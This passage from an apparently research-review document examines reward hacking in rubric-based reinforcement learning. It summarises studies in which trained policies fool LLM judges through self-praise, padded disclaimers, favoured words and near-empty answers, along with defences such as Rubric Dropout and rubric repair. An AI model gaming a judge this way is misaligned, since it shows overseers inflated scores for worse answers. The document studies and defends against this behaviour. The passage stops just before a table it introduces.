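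GPT-OSS-120B was Mahmoud and colleagues' strong training judge, and its low exploitation rate in their runs does not show that a policy could never learn to fool it. Their medical runs lasted fewer than 500 steps, while the policies in Liu and colleagues' experiment found the successful style only after about 700 to 1,000. The comparison is loose because the two groups used different batch sizes and Liu and colleagues' judges gave one overall score instead of checking separate criteria. A panel that must agree unanimously is also probably harder to mislead than a single reference judge.

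### The kinds of mistakes that earned credit

If training pushes a policy towards the easiest source of reward, its false credits might come increasingly from a single weakness in the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this pattern in all 53,447 false credits from their four main runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence on why the training judge was wrong. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into types.

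- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** The criterion asks for a dose and how often to take it, for example, and the answer gives only the dose.
- **Treating something implied as stated (34.6%).** The criterion asks the answer to explain why a drug is unsafe in pregnancy, and the answer only advises against taking it.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The criterion requires a particular claim, and the answer discusses the same subject without making that claim.

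(The examples are invented.) These shares hardly changed during training and were similar in both fields and for both judges. The stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, made the same kinds of mistakes as gpt-4o-mini but gave about one-seventh as many false credits. The judges made the first type of mistake even though they were instructed to accept a criterion only if the answer met every part of it.

The stable mixture counts against the idea that exploitation narrows onto one type of judging error. It is weaker evidence about whether the policy itself settled on one trick, because the sentences described how the judge had failed and were not allowed to mention the subject matter. A habit of touching briefly on every related topic could produce all three types of error at once. Yang and colleagues' *Rubric Dropout* experiments, which also used RubricHub and gpt-4o-mini, provide some evidence of such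 a habit. Late in training, their policy's answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

In all of these experiments, the reward consisted entirely of a learned model's verdicts, so none of the runs measures a shift of effort from exact checks to judged terms. They show how the policy exploited judged criteria when nothing else was rewarded. The rubrics did contain some criteria that a program could have checked. One of Yang and colleagues' examples requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and another requires a calculation in LaTeX, a typesetting format. But gpt-4o-mini judged these along with everything else, and neither group reports separate results for them.

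### What the stronger judge did not fix

At the end of the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, Mahmoud and colleagues used the three panel models to compare the trained policy's answers with the original model's. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they rated the answers without it. The table gives their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

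| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The same models gave both sets of verdicts, so a difference in judge quality cannot explain the reversal. Training with a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B instead of gpt-4o-mini, still helped. The overall rating fell by 0.95 points rather than 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 rather than 1.65 in science. But even in science, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model.

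However, the judges without the rubric had instructions to rate conciseness as one of five qualities and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This probably increased their preference for the original model, whose answers were about a third as long. It can't easily explain the whole result, since the judges also found the trained policy's answers less accurate and less relevant. No human experts compared these answers, so we don't know how strongly a doctor or patient would share the preference.

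Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics themselves are to blame. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% rewarded the absence of errors or other undesirable content. The next table shows how often the policy met each kind of criterion before and after training. The last column gives each kind's contribution to the total rise of about 13.5 points, calculated as the change multiplied by the share of weight.

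| What the criterion requires | Share of weight | Met before | Met after | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | 6.2 |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | 3.2 |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | 2.9 |
| A mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | 0.8 |
| Good style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | 0.6 |
| No factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | 0.1 |
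| No unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −0.3 |

Disclaimers improved the most. One sentence advising the reader to see a doctor can satisfy a disclaimer criterion on almost any medical prompt, and these criteria accounted for over a fifth of the total gain despite having only a twelfth of the weight. This fits the claim that training favours whatever is easiest to raise. It does not require a judging error, because the answers did contain the disclaimers. The policy also learned to include more of the specific statements required by the rubrics, which had half the weight and accounted for nearly half the gain.

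Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters during training. For a given prompt, checkpoints that met more content criteria tended to have longer answers (correlation 0.53) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect was almost unrelated to the number of content criteria met (−0.01). The trained policy's answers therefore seem to have contained more mistakes mainly because they contained more claims.

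These figures are correlations from one trained policy, so they do not show that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the longer answers or the lower ratings. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the policy on HealthBench prompts, whose rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding errors and unwanted content, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. They consider this smaller fall consistent with their explanation, but the balance of the HealthBench rubrics cannot explain it, because the policy had trained on RubricHub and the judges rated the answers without any rubric. A direct test would change the balance of the training rubrics and keep the rest of the recipe the same.

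### Dropping criteria at random

In experiments from August 2026, Yang and colleagues kept the weak judge and the flawed rubrics but changed which criteria counted at each step. They trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub's medical and science prompts. The training judge, gpt-4o-mini, and the reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded answers to prompts from other collections with different rubrics.

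In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model and ordinary rubric rewards, the training judge's and reference judge's scores both rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training score kept rising to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, the reference score fell by 21.5 points from its peak.

Yang and colleagues rely on this divergence rather than the size of the gap. A judge that always scores 20 points too high would raise its whole curve, but it would not make one curve fall while the other rises. They acknowledge that the reference judge's errors could also change with the policy's style, which this comparison cannot rule out.

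Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, removes a random part of each rubric at every training step. If m_j is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that goes, the reward becomes

R = (m_1 w_1 c_1 + … + m_k w_k c_k) / (m_1 w_1 + … + m_k w_k)

The rewards for all 16 answers to a prompt are based on the same remaining criteria, so they are comparable. At least three criteria are always kept. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls. The table shows the reference judge's average score between steps 400 and 600.

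| Model and field | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout barely changed the best score each run reached. It mainly slowed the later decline, and this advantage lasted when Yang and colleagues extended the 8B runs to two full passes through the data. Stopping the medical run without dropout at its peak would give a slightly better result than training with dropout to the end. Finding that peak requires a reference judge or a substitute, such as the signal that Mahmoud and colleagues compute from the policy's own word probabilities.

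Some of the medical gains may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues ran almost every configuration only once, but they trained the 4B medical policy with 50% dropout twice. One run scored 26.2, the figure in the table, and the other scored 23.1, just below the run without dropout. This 3.1-point difference between identical configurations is larger than any of the medical gains. The 8B model's gains of 6 to 7 points in science are more convincing.

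At step 600, Yang and colleagues compared the two judges' verdicts on each positively weighted criterion. The results for the 8B model were as follows.

| Field and reward | Training judge accepted | Reference judge accepted | Over-credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, no dropout | 87.7% | 48.7% | 41.5% |
| Medicine, 50% dropped | 87.1% | 52.3% | 37.9% |
| Science, no dropout | 89.5% | 46.0% | 43.4% |
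| Science, 50% dropped | 88.3% | 53.4% | 34.7% |

Almost all of the training judge's errors were false credit, meaning it accepted criteria that the reference judge rejected. It made the opposite error on at most 3.1% of all criteria. The training judge accepted about the same share of criteria for policies trained with and without dropout, but the reference judge agreed with more of those acceptances with dropout. Even so, over a third of all criteria received false credit.

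Yang and colleagues report how often the reference judge accepted each kind of criterion, though they do not break down over-credit the same way. In medicine, dropout raised acceptance from 31.3% to 44.0% on criteria about the user's situation, but only from 35.4% to 35.9% on criteria about communication. In science, it added 14 points on criteria calling for a comparison and 4 on those calling for an example. Without dropout, the policy seems to have neglected the requirements that demand the most thought about the particular question. The 4B model did not show the same pattern with half the criteria dropped. In medicine, it gained only half a point on criteria about the user's situation, and in science it lost a point on comparisons.

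Dropping criteria individually leaves a loophole when several of them reward the same thing. If three criteria all reward a clear structure and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also grouped criteria with similar wording and removed each group as a unit. This improved the reference score by 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout in all six combinations of field and model size. The 2.8-point gain depends on the weaker of the two 4B medical runs, and averaging the repeated runs reduces it to about 0.9.

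Changing the weights instead of dropping criteria worsened the results. POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the sampled answers differ, lowered the late medical score from 28.2 to 27.0 and increased over-crediting from 40.4% to 42.2%. Yang and colleagues suggest that these criteria may be the ones the policy is learning to exploit. Their version left out two parts of the original method, so this is only a partial test.

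### Uncertainty as a defence against gaming

Economists have long considered whether to keep people uncertain about what will earn a reward. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates who do not know which topics an examination will cover have to study all of them. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) modeled this idea in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* by extending Holmstrom and Milgrom's account of an employee with two tasks.

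In their model, one task costs the employee λ times as much effort as the other, and only the employee knows which. The employer wants both done. If the pay scheme is fixed in advance, no choice of linear contracts can induce both types of employee to work on both tasks. The employer can instead commit to a coin toss that takes place after the work is done. One task then pays at a rate β and the other at a lower rate kβ. An employee who dislikes risk will spread effort across the tasks to avoid a bad outcome. If h is the effort on the easier task, l the effort on the harder one and r the employee's aversion to risk, then as long as both efforts are positive,

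h + λl = β(1 + k)/(1 + λ)

h − l = ln((λ − k)/(1 − kλ)) / (rβ(1 − k))

In an example with λ = 1.2, β = 1 and k = 0, only the task chosen by the coin toss pays. With r = 2, the employee puts 0.26 into the easier task and 0.17 into the harder one. With r = 1, the efforts are 0.31 and 0.12. Once r falls below about 0.4, the employee puts no effort into the harder task.

The comparison with Rubric Dropout fails because standard training maximises the average reward and has no aversion to risk. In Ederer and colleagues' model, an agent like that puts all its effort into the easier task whether or not the employer tosses a coin. Yang and colleagues' analysis leads to a similar conclusion. If each criterion is removed with probability f, the average advantage before GRPO divides by the standard deviation is (1 − f) times its value under the full rubric, so the easiest criterion to exploit remains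 the easiest on average. Dropout also adds noise, especially to answers whose lead depends on a single heavily weighted criterion, but Yang and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation of their results.

Dropout may have a more direct effect in GRPO because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a group contains two answers that differ only because one uses a shortcut to satisfy one extra criterion. GRPO gives the answer with the shortcut an advantage of 1 and the other −1, however small the criterion's weight. If training drops that criterion half the time, the answers tie in those cases and both get an advantage of 0, so the shortcut's average advantage falls to 0.5. An answer that is better on six criteria loses its lead only when all six are dropped. If each is dropped independently, this happens once in 64 times, and the answer's average advantage is still 0.98.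 Dropout can therefore favour improvement across many criteria over a shortcut that satisfies only one, even without any aversion to risk. It does not protect against self-praise that sways the judge on every criterion, because the effect of self-praise survives the removal of some criteria as well as real quality does.

Ederer and colleagues also prove that an employer who knows which task is easier does better with a fixed scheme. By analogy, a developer who has identified the criterion a policy exploits would do better to correct it than to drop criteria at random.

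### Repairing the rubric before training

Developers can also look for exploitable criteria before a policy does. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a loop in which one language model writes an answer that satisfies a rubric but fails the task, another confirms the failure, and a third revises the rubric so that the answer loses reward. In one example, a rubric about the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that correctly names Paris but places it in Asia, and the revision adds a check for that error. The loop runs for at most seven rounds and also requires each criterion to test only one thing, which should reduce partial credit for compound criteria.

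The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time across nine test sets, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics. The repairs added little length, raising the average number of criteria from 4.4 to 4.7 in one test. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, including every comparison that adjusted for length or style. *Rubric Armor* treats this as indirect evidence of less reward hacking, since it did not track false credit during training. The repairs also rely on a model to identify bad answers, so a flaw that the model misses can remain in the rubric.

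## What makes one judged term easier to exploit than another?

Developers are unlikely to find every flaw in a judge or a rubric, and the flaws can be severe. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that some judges, including leading commercial models, gave credit to answers with almost no content. It would therefore help developers to know which flaw training will exploit first. The claim that training exploits the easiest term can tell them only if they can measure in advance how easy each term is to exploit. Otherwise "easiest" just means whichever term the policy ended up inflating.

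### A reward with one known flaw

Ordinary judges have many overlapping flaws, such as those Mahmoud and colleagues found in unmodified judges, and it is hard to study one of them alone. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built CHERRL, a training environment that adds a single known bias to a judge's score. The reward is

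R = C + αB

C is a language model's rubric score from 0 to 1, which Wang and colleagues treat as clean. B is 1 if a second judge finds a particular pattern in the answer, such as self-praise, and 0 otherwise. α sets the size of the bonus and was 0.5 in the main runs. An answer with a clean score of 0.5 could therefore earn as much by praising itself as a perfect answer without self-praise.

One term of this composite reward is deliberately weak. The second judge may detect the pattern accurately, but the pattern doesn't help the user, so any rise in B only inflates the reward. C is also imperfect, but in a small check it differed from human grades by only 0.095 on average.

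The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a collection of instruction-following tasks. Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges. The four biases rewarded favoured words, a warm tone, explicit self-praise and a strict layout. Wang and colleagues dated the onset of hacking to the point where the bonus added about 0.1 to the average reward (at α = 0.5, a fifth of the answers earned it) and the pattern appeared in roughly 15–30% of the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result.

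| Dataset | Bias | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Favoured words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Strict layout | none | – |
| VerInstruct | Favoured words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Strict layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Warm tone | none | – |

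The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. The bonus was the same size in all of them, but exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478.

### Patterns that accompany good answers

Wang and colleagues distinguish a bias's discoverability, which is how soon the policy finds it, from its exploitability, which is how fast the pattern spreads afterwards. They explain discoverability by how often the pattern already appears in good answers, meaning those with a clean score above 0.5. They measure this with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a good answer contains the pattern divided by the odds that any other answer does.

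Suppose 40 of 100 answers are good. Self-praise appears in 4 of the good answers and in 10 of the other 60. The odds of self-praise are 4/36, or 0.11, among the good answers and 10/50, or 0.20, among the other answers, so the odds ratio is 0.56. A ratio above 1 would mean that self-praise was more common in good answers.

In both datasets, the bias with the lowest ratio had the latest onset and the bias with the highest ratio had the earliest. If the ratio were unrelated to onset, chance would produce this order in both datasets one time in 36. However, Wang and colleagues calculated the ratios from the first 60 steps of training, and the tone bias took hold only eight steps later, so the ratios were not strictly a forecast.

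The odds ratio also has too small an effect to explain such different onsets by itself. By the earlier formula, a habit with frequency q and extra reward d grows at a rate of q(1 − q)d. In the example above, 29% of self-praising answers are good, compared with 42% of the others. If good answers had a clean score of 1 and the rest 0, self-praise would lower the average clean score by 0.13 and add 0.5 from the bonus, so d would be 0.37. With an odds ratio of 1, d would be 0.5. While a habit is rare, the wait before it spreads is roughly proportional to 1/(qd), so the lower d would lengthen the wait by about a third, whereas self-praise on HealthBench took almost seven times as long as the warm tone.

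A difference in q could easily be that large, but the odds ratio does not measure it. A pattern can have a ratio of 1 whether it appears in 1% or half of answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy missed two of the biases because those patterns were rare in the relevant dataset.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, examined both factors by altering an exact checker for arithmetic problems to accept any answer containing a chosen word or phrase. For each phrase, they measured how often it appeared before training and its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that answers containing it would have earned from a correct checker. Common phrases took over whether they accompanied correct or wrong answers. Rare phrases spread if they accompanied correct answers and tended to die out if they accompanied wrong ones. This supports the idea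 that a link with good answers makes a flaw easier to discover, and shows that the link matters most for rare patterns.

A formal account of this link comes from Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They divide answers into correct ones (G), errors that the checker accepts (H) and rejected ones (N), and assume that the checker never rejects a correct answer. For each group, s is the direction in which a small change to the model raises the group's log-probability fastest. If h is the share of errors among accepted answers, that share grows when

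(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + h ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first part is positive when learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. Accepted errors then gain share even when they are rare. If the first part is −0.5 and the squared distance is 1.25, accepted errors gain share only once they exceed 40% of accepted answers.

### How easily the model can produce the pattern

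To explain why some biases are easier to exploit, Wang and colleagues asked the untrained Qwen3-4B to produce each pattern directly, 300 times per bias. It succeeded every time with the favoured words, 98.7% of the time with the warm tone and 95% with self-praise, but only 66% of the time with the strict layout. The layout was also the only pattern that spread slowly after its onset. Its prevalence on VerInstruct took 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whereas the favoured words on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% in 18 steps.

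This explanation is plausible, but it depends on a single slow case. Also, a model that can produce a pattern on request may not learn to produce it unprompted. Qwen3-4B could write in a warm tone almost whenever asked, yet on VerInstruct it never learned to do so for the bonus.

### Changing the size of the bonus

In further runs, Wang and colleagues set α to 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 for two of the biases.

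| Bias and dataset | α | Onset (step) | Step at 20% prevalence | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured words, HealthBench | 0.3 | 133 | 139 | 0.79 |
| Favoured words, HealthBench | 0.5 | 91 | 93 | 0.91 |
| Favoured words, HealthBench | 1.0 | 70 | 80 | 0.87 |
| Strict layout, VerInstruct | 0.3 | 316 | 171 | 0.88 |
| Strict layout, VerInstruct | 0.5 | 301 | 171 | 0.86 |
| Strict layout, VerInstruct | 1.0 | 262 | 169 | 0.95 |

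A larger bonus led to an earlier onset for both biases. For the layout, this may be partly due to how onset is defined. The average bonus equals α times the share of answers that earn it, so when α is larger, the average reaches a fixed threshold with fewer such answers. The layout reached 20% prevalence at almost the same step regardless of α, but the favoured words spread sooner with a larger bonus.

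The size of the bonus had little effect on the speed after onset. The layout took 140 to 143 steps to go from 20% to 30% at every value of α. The favoured words took 29 steps to go from 20% to 60% at α = 0.3, and 18 and 20 steps at the higher values.

Wang and colleagues also state that biases with lower odds ratios took longer to discover at every value of α, but their figures show the opposite at α = 0.3 and α = 1.0, where the favoured words had the lower ratio and a much earlier onset. The two biases come from different datasets, so this does not overturn the order found within each dataset, but it means a developer could not use the ratio alone to predict which flaw a policy will find first.

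### The first flaw found may not be the worst

Self-praise took longest to discover and lowered scores the most. Training on HealthBench without a bonus raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus, the score ended at 44.4 for favoured words, 43.2 for tone and 36.1 for self-praise. Training on VerInstruct without a bonus raised the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3. With a bonus, the score fell to 27.3 for either favoured words or layout, and to 23.7 for self-praise.

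Egashira and colleagues found a similar difference with two altered checkers. When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the policy put it in front of mostly sound reasoning, and accuracy improved but levelled off too early. When the word was "python", the policy wrote code with an invented output, and accuracy collapsed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the final accuracies as 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. The survey supports the earlier point that a checker's error rate matters less than whether the policy can exploit its errors.

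### Measuring the cost before training

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) provide the best evidence that developers can predict the first exploit. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems, using a judge's verdict as the only reward. Before training, they measured how often the policy produced each of 14 known kinds of empty answer and how often the judge accepted it. They call the product of these rates the exposure. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 3% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about 4.6 rewards per step, while one that appears in 1% and that the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 2.3.

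The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6 and the highest frequency in only 2. Doubling the exposure also roughly halved the time before exploitation began.

In six further runs, only two patterns competed, and the more frequent one was less likely to fool the judge. Exposure correctly predicted that the more frequent pattern would win in four of these runs and that the other would win in the remaining two.

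A refined score predicted even better which patterns a policy would exploit. It subtracts the judge's average acceptance rate, m, from the acceptance rate of the pattern, a:

q(a − m) / √(m(1 − m))

For a rare pattern, this is the growth rate q(1 − q)d from the earlier argument, divided by the standard deviation, as in GRPO. The subtraction matters because a pattern spreads only if it gets a higher reward than the policy's other answers. In one run, the judge accepted a pattern 30% of the time and the policy's answers overall 26% of the time. That pattern did not spread, although it had the highest exposure of those available.

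Exploitation also depends on the prompts. It occurred only on hard problems, where the vulnerable judges at first accepted about a fifth of all answers. On easy problems they accepted nearly two thirds, so an accepted empty answer had a much smaller advantage over the rest of its group.

Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In six runs a second pattern became common later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once most answers used the first pattern, only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate could still earn more than average. Such a pattern could spread if the policy still produced it often enough.

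These experiments show which of several available patterns a policy will exploit, but not how such patterns would arise naturally. The original model produced such empty answers only 19 times in 174,760, too rarely for training to reinforce them, so Lyu and colleagues had to add them through fine-tuning. Three comparison runs without the added answers showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

### What happens after a repair

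If flaws compete, fixing one should help another. Lyu and colleagues tested this in two runs by blocking the winning pattern with a rule. A different pattern won each time, only 10 steps later than the original in one run and 20 in the other.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect with a learned reward model. They subtracted a length penalty to discourage long answers. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41% and the policy expressed more confidence in its answers. Each setting had four runs, and neither change appeared without the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the optimization pressure moved from length to confidence. A simpler possible explanation is that the policy dropped expressions of doubt because they take up words.

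### A test with several weak terms

CHERRL added only one bias per run, so it shows how long the policy takes to find each bias but not which one it would exploit if several were present. It also used a single small policy, and other models could behave differently. Gupta and Joshi list CHERRL among results that rest on a single seed or a single pairing of policy and judge. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), models learned to favour option A in maths questions, but when and how strongly they did so varied across models and seeds.

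The patterns in Lyu and colleagues' runs competed within a single yes-or-no verdict. An answer that consisted of one empty pattern had little room for another, and a second pattern could not raise a reward that was already 1. With a composite reward, one answer can contain both self-praise and the favoured words and earn both bonuses, so the patterns might spread together.

A direct test could use the running example, with equal weights of 0.3 on J1 and J2. Researchers would build a different flaw into each judge and choose patterns with these properties:

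| Term | Answers with the pattern before training | Chance that it wins false credit | Initial gain in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | 10% | 50% | 0.0135 |
| J2 | 1% | 100% | 0.0030 |

The gains assume that the judges would otherwise reject these answers. J2 is the weaker term, but J1 is easier to inflate. Researchers would train policies with the flaw in J1 only, in J2 only, in both and in neither, using several seeds and more than one model. They would then swap the patterns between the terms to check that the result did not depend on what each term judges.

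If optimization favors the term that is easiest to exploit, J1 should inflate first when both flaws are present. If the flaws compete, J2 should also inflate later than it does when its flaw is the only one. The pass rate on T would show whether false credit comes at the expense of the tests. If the pass rate rose equally fast in all four versions, the flaws would be adding false credit without drawing effort away from the code. If it fell even with neither flaw, judging errors could not be the cause, and the combining rule would be a more likely explanation.

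A further version could leave a gap in the unit tests, so that a hard-checked term could be exploited too. Zhang's method of sampling programs before training could measure how often the policy already passes those tests with wrong code. Researchers could then choose a flawed program check and a flawed judge with the same initial gain, and test whether the policy still inflates the judged term first.

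## Does the rule structure expose the shift or hide it?

Researchers who plant a flaw in a reward know which term to watch, but in an ordinary training run the developer has to notice from the logs that a term is rising for the wrong reason. A composite reward gives the developer a separate curve for each term, while a single overall rating gives only one. The extra curves may expose a shift of effort, but they may also hide one if the developer mistakes a judge's verdicts for facts.

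### The case that structure exposes the shift

Suppose a developer logs every term of the running example at two points in training.

| | Step 100 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests pass (T) | 60% | 50% |
| Judge accepts the explanation (J1) | 40% | 80% |
| Judge accepts the edge cases (J2) | 50% | 60% |
| Total reward | 0.52 | 0.61 |

The total has risen by 17%, but the first row shows that the code is getting worse. If a judge had given each answer one overall rating, and the average had risen from 0.52 to 0.61, the developer would have had no reason to suspect that the code was getting worse. Outsiders are in this position with OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, since they cannot check which of its reward signals rose.

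Separate terms are also easier to audit. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that rubrics are more interpretable and controllable than overall ratings because they break quality into readable subgoals. They could sort false credits by type, and find that disclaimers earned more than their share of the gains, only because the judge had ruled on each criterion separately. Human experts also find narrow questions easier. For example, a doctor can judge whether an answer gives the right dose more reliably than whether it deserves a 6 or a 7. If an expert checks 100 explanations that the judge accepted and finds 20 of them wrong, the developer can estimate the false credit rate at 20%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points.

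Terms can sometimes be checked against one another. If the judge accepts that the code handles an empty list, but a unit test with an empty list fails, either the judge or the test is wrong. A developer who logs how often this happens gets a rough measure of false credit without extra evaluation, but only where a judged term and a program check cover the same requirement.

Finally, a developer can repair one term without changing the others. He et al. stopped their policy's self-praise by adding two criteria to each rubric. With a single overall rating, they would have had to change the judge's instructions and hope its other standards stayed the same.

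In the medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the weighted sum of separate criteria was easier to inspect than a single rating of the whole list, but training on the weighted sum did more damage.

### The case that structure hides the shift

Two different changes could produce the second row of the table. Suppose the judge accepts every correct explanation and, at step 100, one in seven wrong ones. An acceptance rate of 40% then means 30% of the explanations are correct. If the judge is equally reliable at step 200, a rate of 80% means 77% are now correct. But the policy may instead have learned to write confident summaries that lead the judge to accept five in seven wrong explanations, while the share of correct explanations is still 30%. The acceptance rate would also be 80%, but 62.5% of the accepted explanations would be wrong.

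Nothing in the log distinguishes these cases. A developer who named the column `explanation_correct` will probably assume the first, especially if the column is next to test results computed by a program. A name such as `judge_accepted_explanation` would be less misleading, but it would not help the developer tell which case is true.

Yang and colleagues' dropout experiments show how little the training judge's verdicts can reveal. In the science domain, the policy trained on full rubrics did slightly better according to the training judge, but the policy trained with half the criteria dropped did clearly better according to the reference judge.

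A formal rule can add to the false confidence. With the condition

`tests_pass AND judge("the explanation is correct")`

a developer can prove that no answer earns the reward unless both parts come out true. The proof concerns the values that the program receives. If 62.5% of the explanations that the judge accepts are wrong, the program can apply the rule perfectly and still reward mostly wrong explanations.

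### Reward machines with unreliable labels

Researchers have studied this problem in reward machines, the automata that track an agent's progress through a task. The usual theory assumes that the conditions that hold at each step are detected perfectly. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) examines what happens when a fallible model detects them.

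In the simplest example from Li, Chen and colleagues, a robot has to dig up gold and deliver it to a depot. The reward machine for the task is correct, but the robot cannot tell gold from iron pyrite, which is worthless. It has only a model's estimate of the probability that each cell of the map contains gold. The researchers compared several ways of using these estimates.

One method treats any estimate of at least 50% as a fact. The model estimates a 60% chance of gold in a cell that actually contains pyrite, so when the robot digs there, its reward machine moves on to the delivery stage. The trained robots often dug at this cell and went straight to the depot with nothing of value.

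Another method keeps the probabilities but treats every dig as independent evidence. If the model gives a cell a 30% chance of containing gold, the robot's belief that it has found some after k digs there is

1 − 0.7^k

The robot's belief that it has found gold is 30% after one dig, 51% after two and 83% after five. The real chance stays at 30%, because every dig in the same cell yields the same mineral. The trained robots dug repeatedly in one place, which raised their belief without getting them any gold. In a household task, agents using this method often stayed in the entrance hall while their belief that the kitchen was clean kept rising.

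A third method estimates progress from the whole history, so repeated digs in a cell count only once. Robots that used this method dug in several different cells. Across all four test environments, it did about as well as an agent with perfect labels. It solved the problem by modeling how the errors were related, without changing the task's rules.

The same mistake is easy to make with a rubric. Suppose a judge has a 20% chance of wrongly accepting each of three criteria. If the errors were independent, it would wrongly accept all three only 0.8% of the time. If the errors always occur together because the same confident tone causes them, that figure rises to 20%, and three passes in the log provide only as much evidence as one.

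Even a correct set of rules can be a poor choice when the labels are noisy. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a perfect handwritten reward machine for fetching coffee and taking it to an office, while another agent had to learn its machine from noisy labels. The two ended up doing about equally well when only the coffee sensor was noisy, but the agent with the learned machine did better when the sensors for coffee, the office and an obstacle were all noisy. With the handwritten machine, sensor errors moved a little of the agent's belief from "not started" to "finished" at each step, and the episode ended once belief in "finished" reached 50%. If 0.2% of the remaining belief moved at each step, the episode would end after about 350 steps, short of the 500-step limit. The learned machine accumulated this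 false belief more slowly.

These experiments are only partly comparable to training on a judge's verdicts. The sensor errors that Parac, Nodari and colleagues simulated occurred at random, and Li, Chen and colleagues trained their agents on true rewards, so the agents were never rewarded for a mistaken belief. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model judged from images whether a simulated robot had assembled a nut, and its verdict was the reward. The model often reported success too early. The robot's rewards rose during training, so a developer who looked only at the log of "task complete" verdicts would have seen steady improvement, but the robot never completed the task.

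### A tool-writing run that collapsed in one step

The most detailed account of separate logs in use comes from a failed training run. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced SMITH, a method that trains one model both to write software tools and to use them. For each tool, the model writes a Python function and a schema, a structured description of the function's name and parameters. The model that later uses the tool sees only the schema, so the function named there has to exist in the code.

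In an early version of SMITH, the reward for writing a tool was

R = F + E + 0.5 J

A program computed F, from 0 to 1, by comparing the name and parameters in the schema with those in the code. E was the share of test questions that a model answered correctly with the tool. J, from −0.5 to 1, was another language model's rating of the tool's quality. If the schema named a function that was missing from the code, the program ended the attempt and gave it zero. The judge's scoring rule only halved the score for the same fault.

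Tam and colleagues logged these figures at each training step. The last two columns are the two ways of failing the program's first check.

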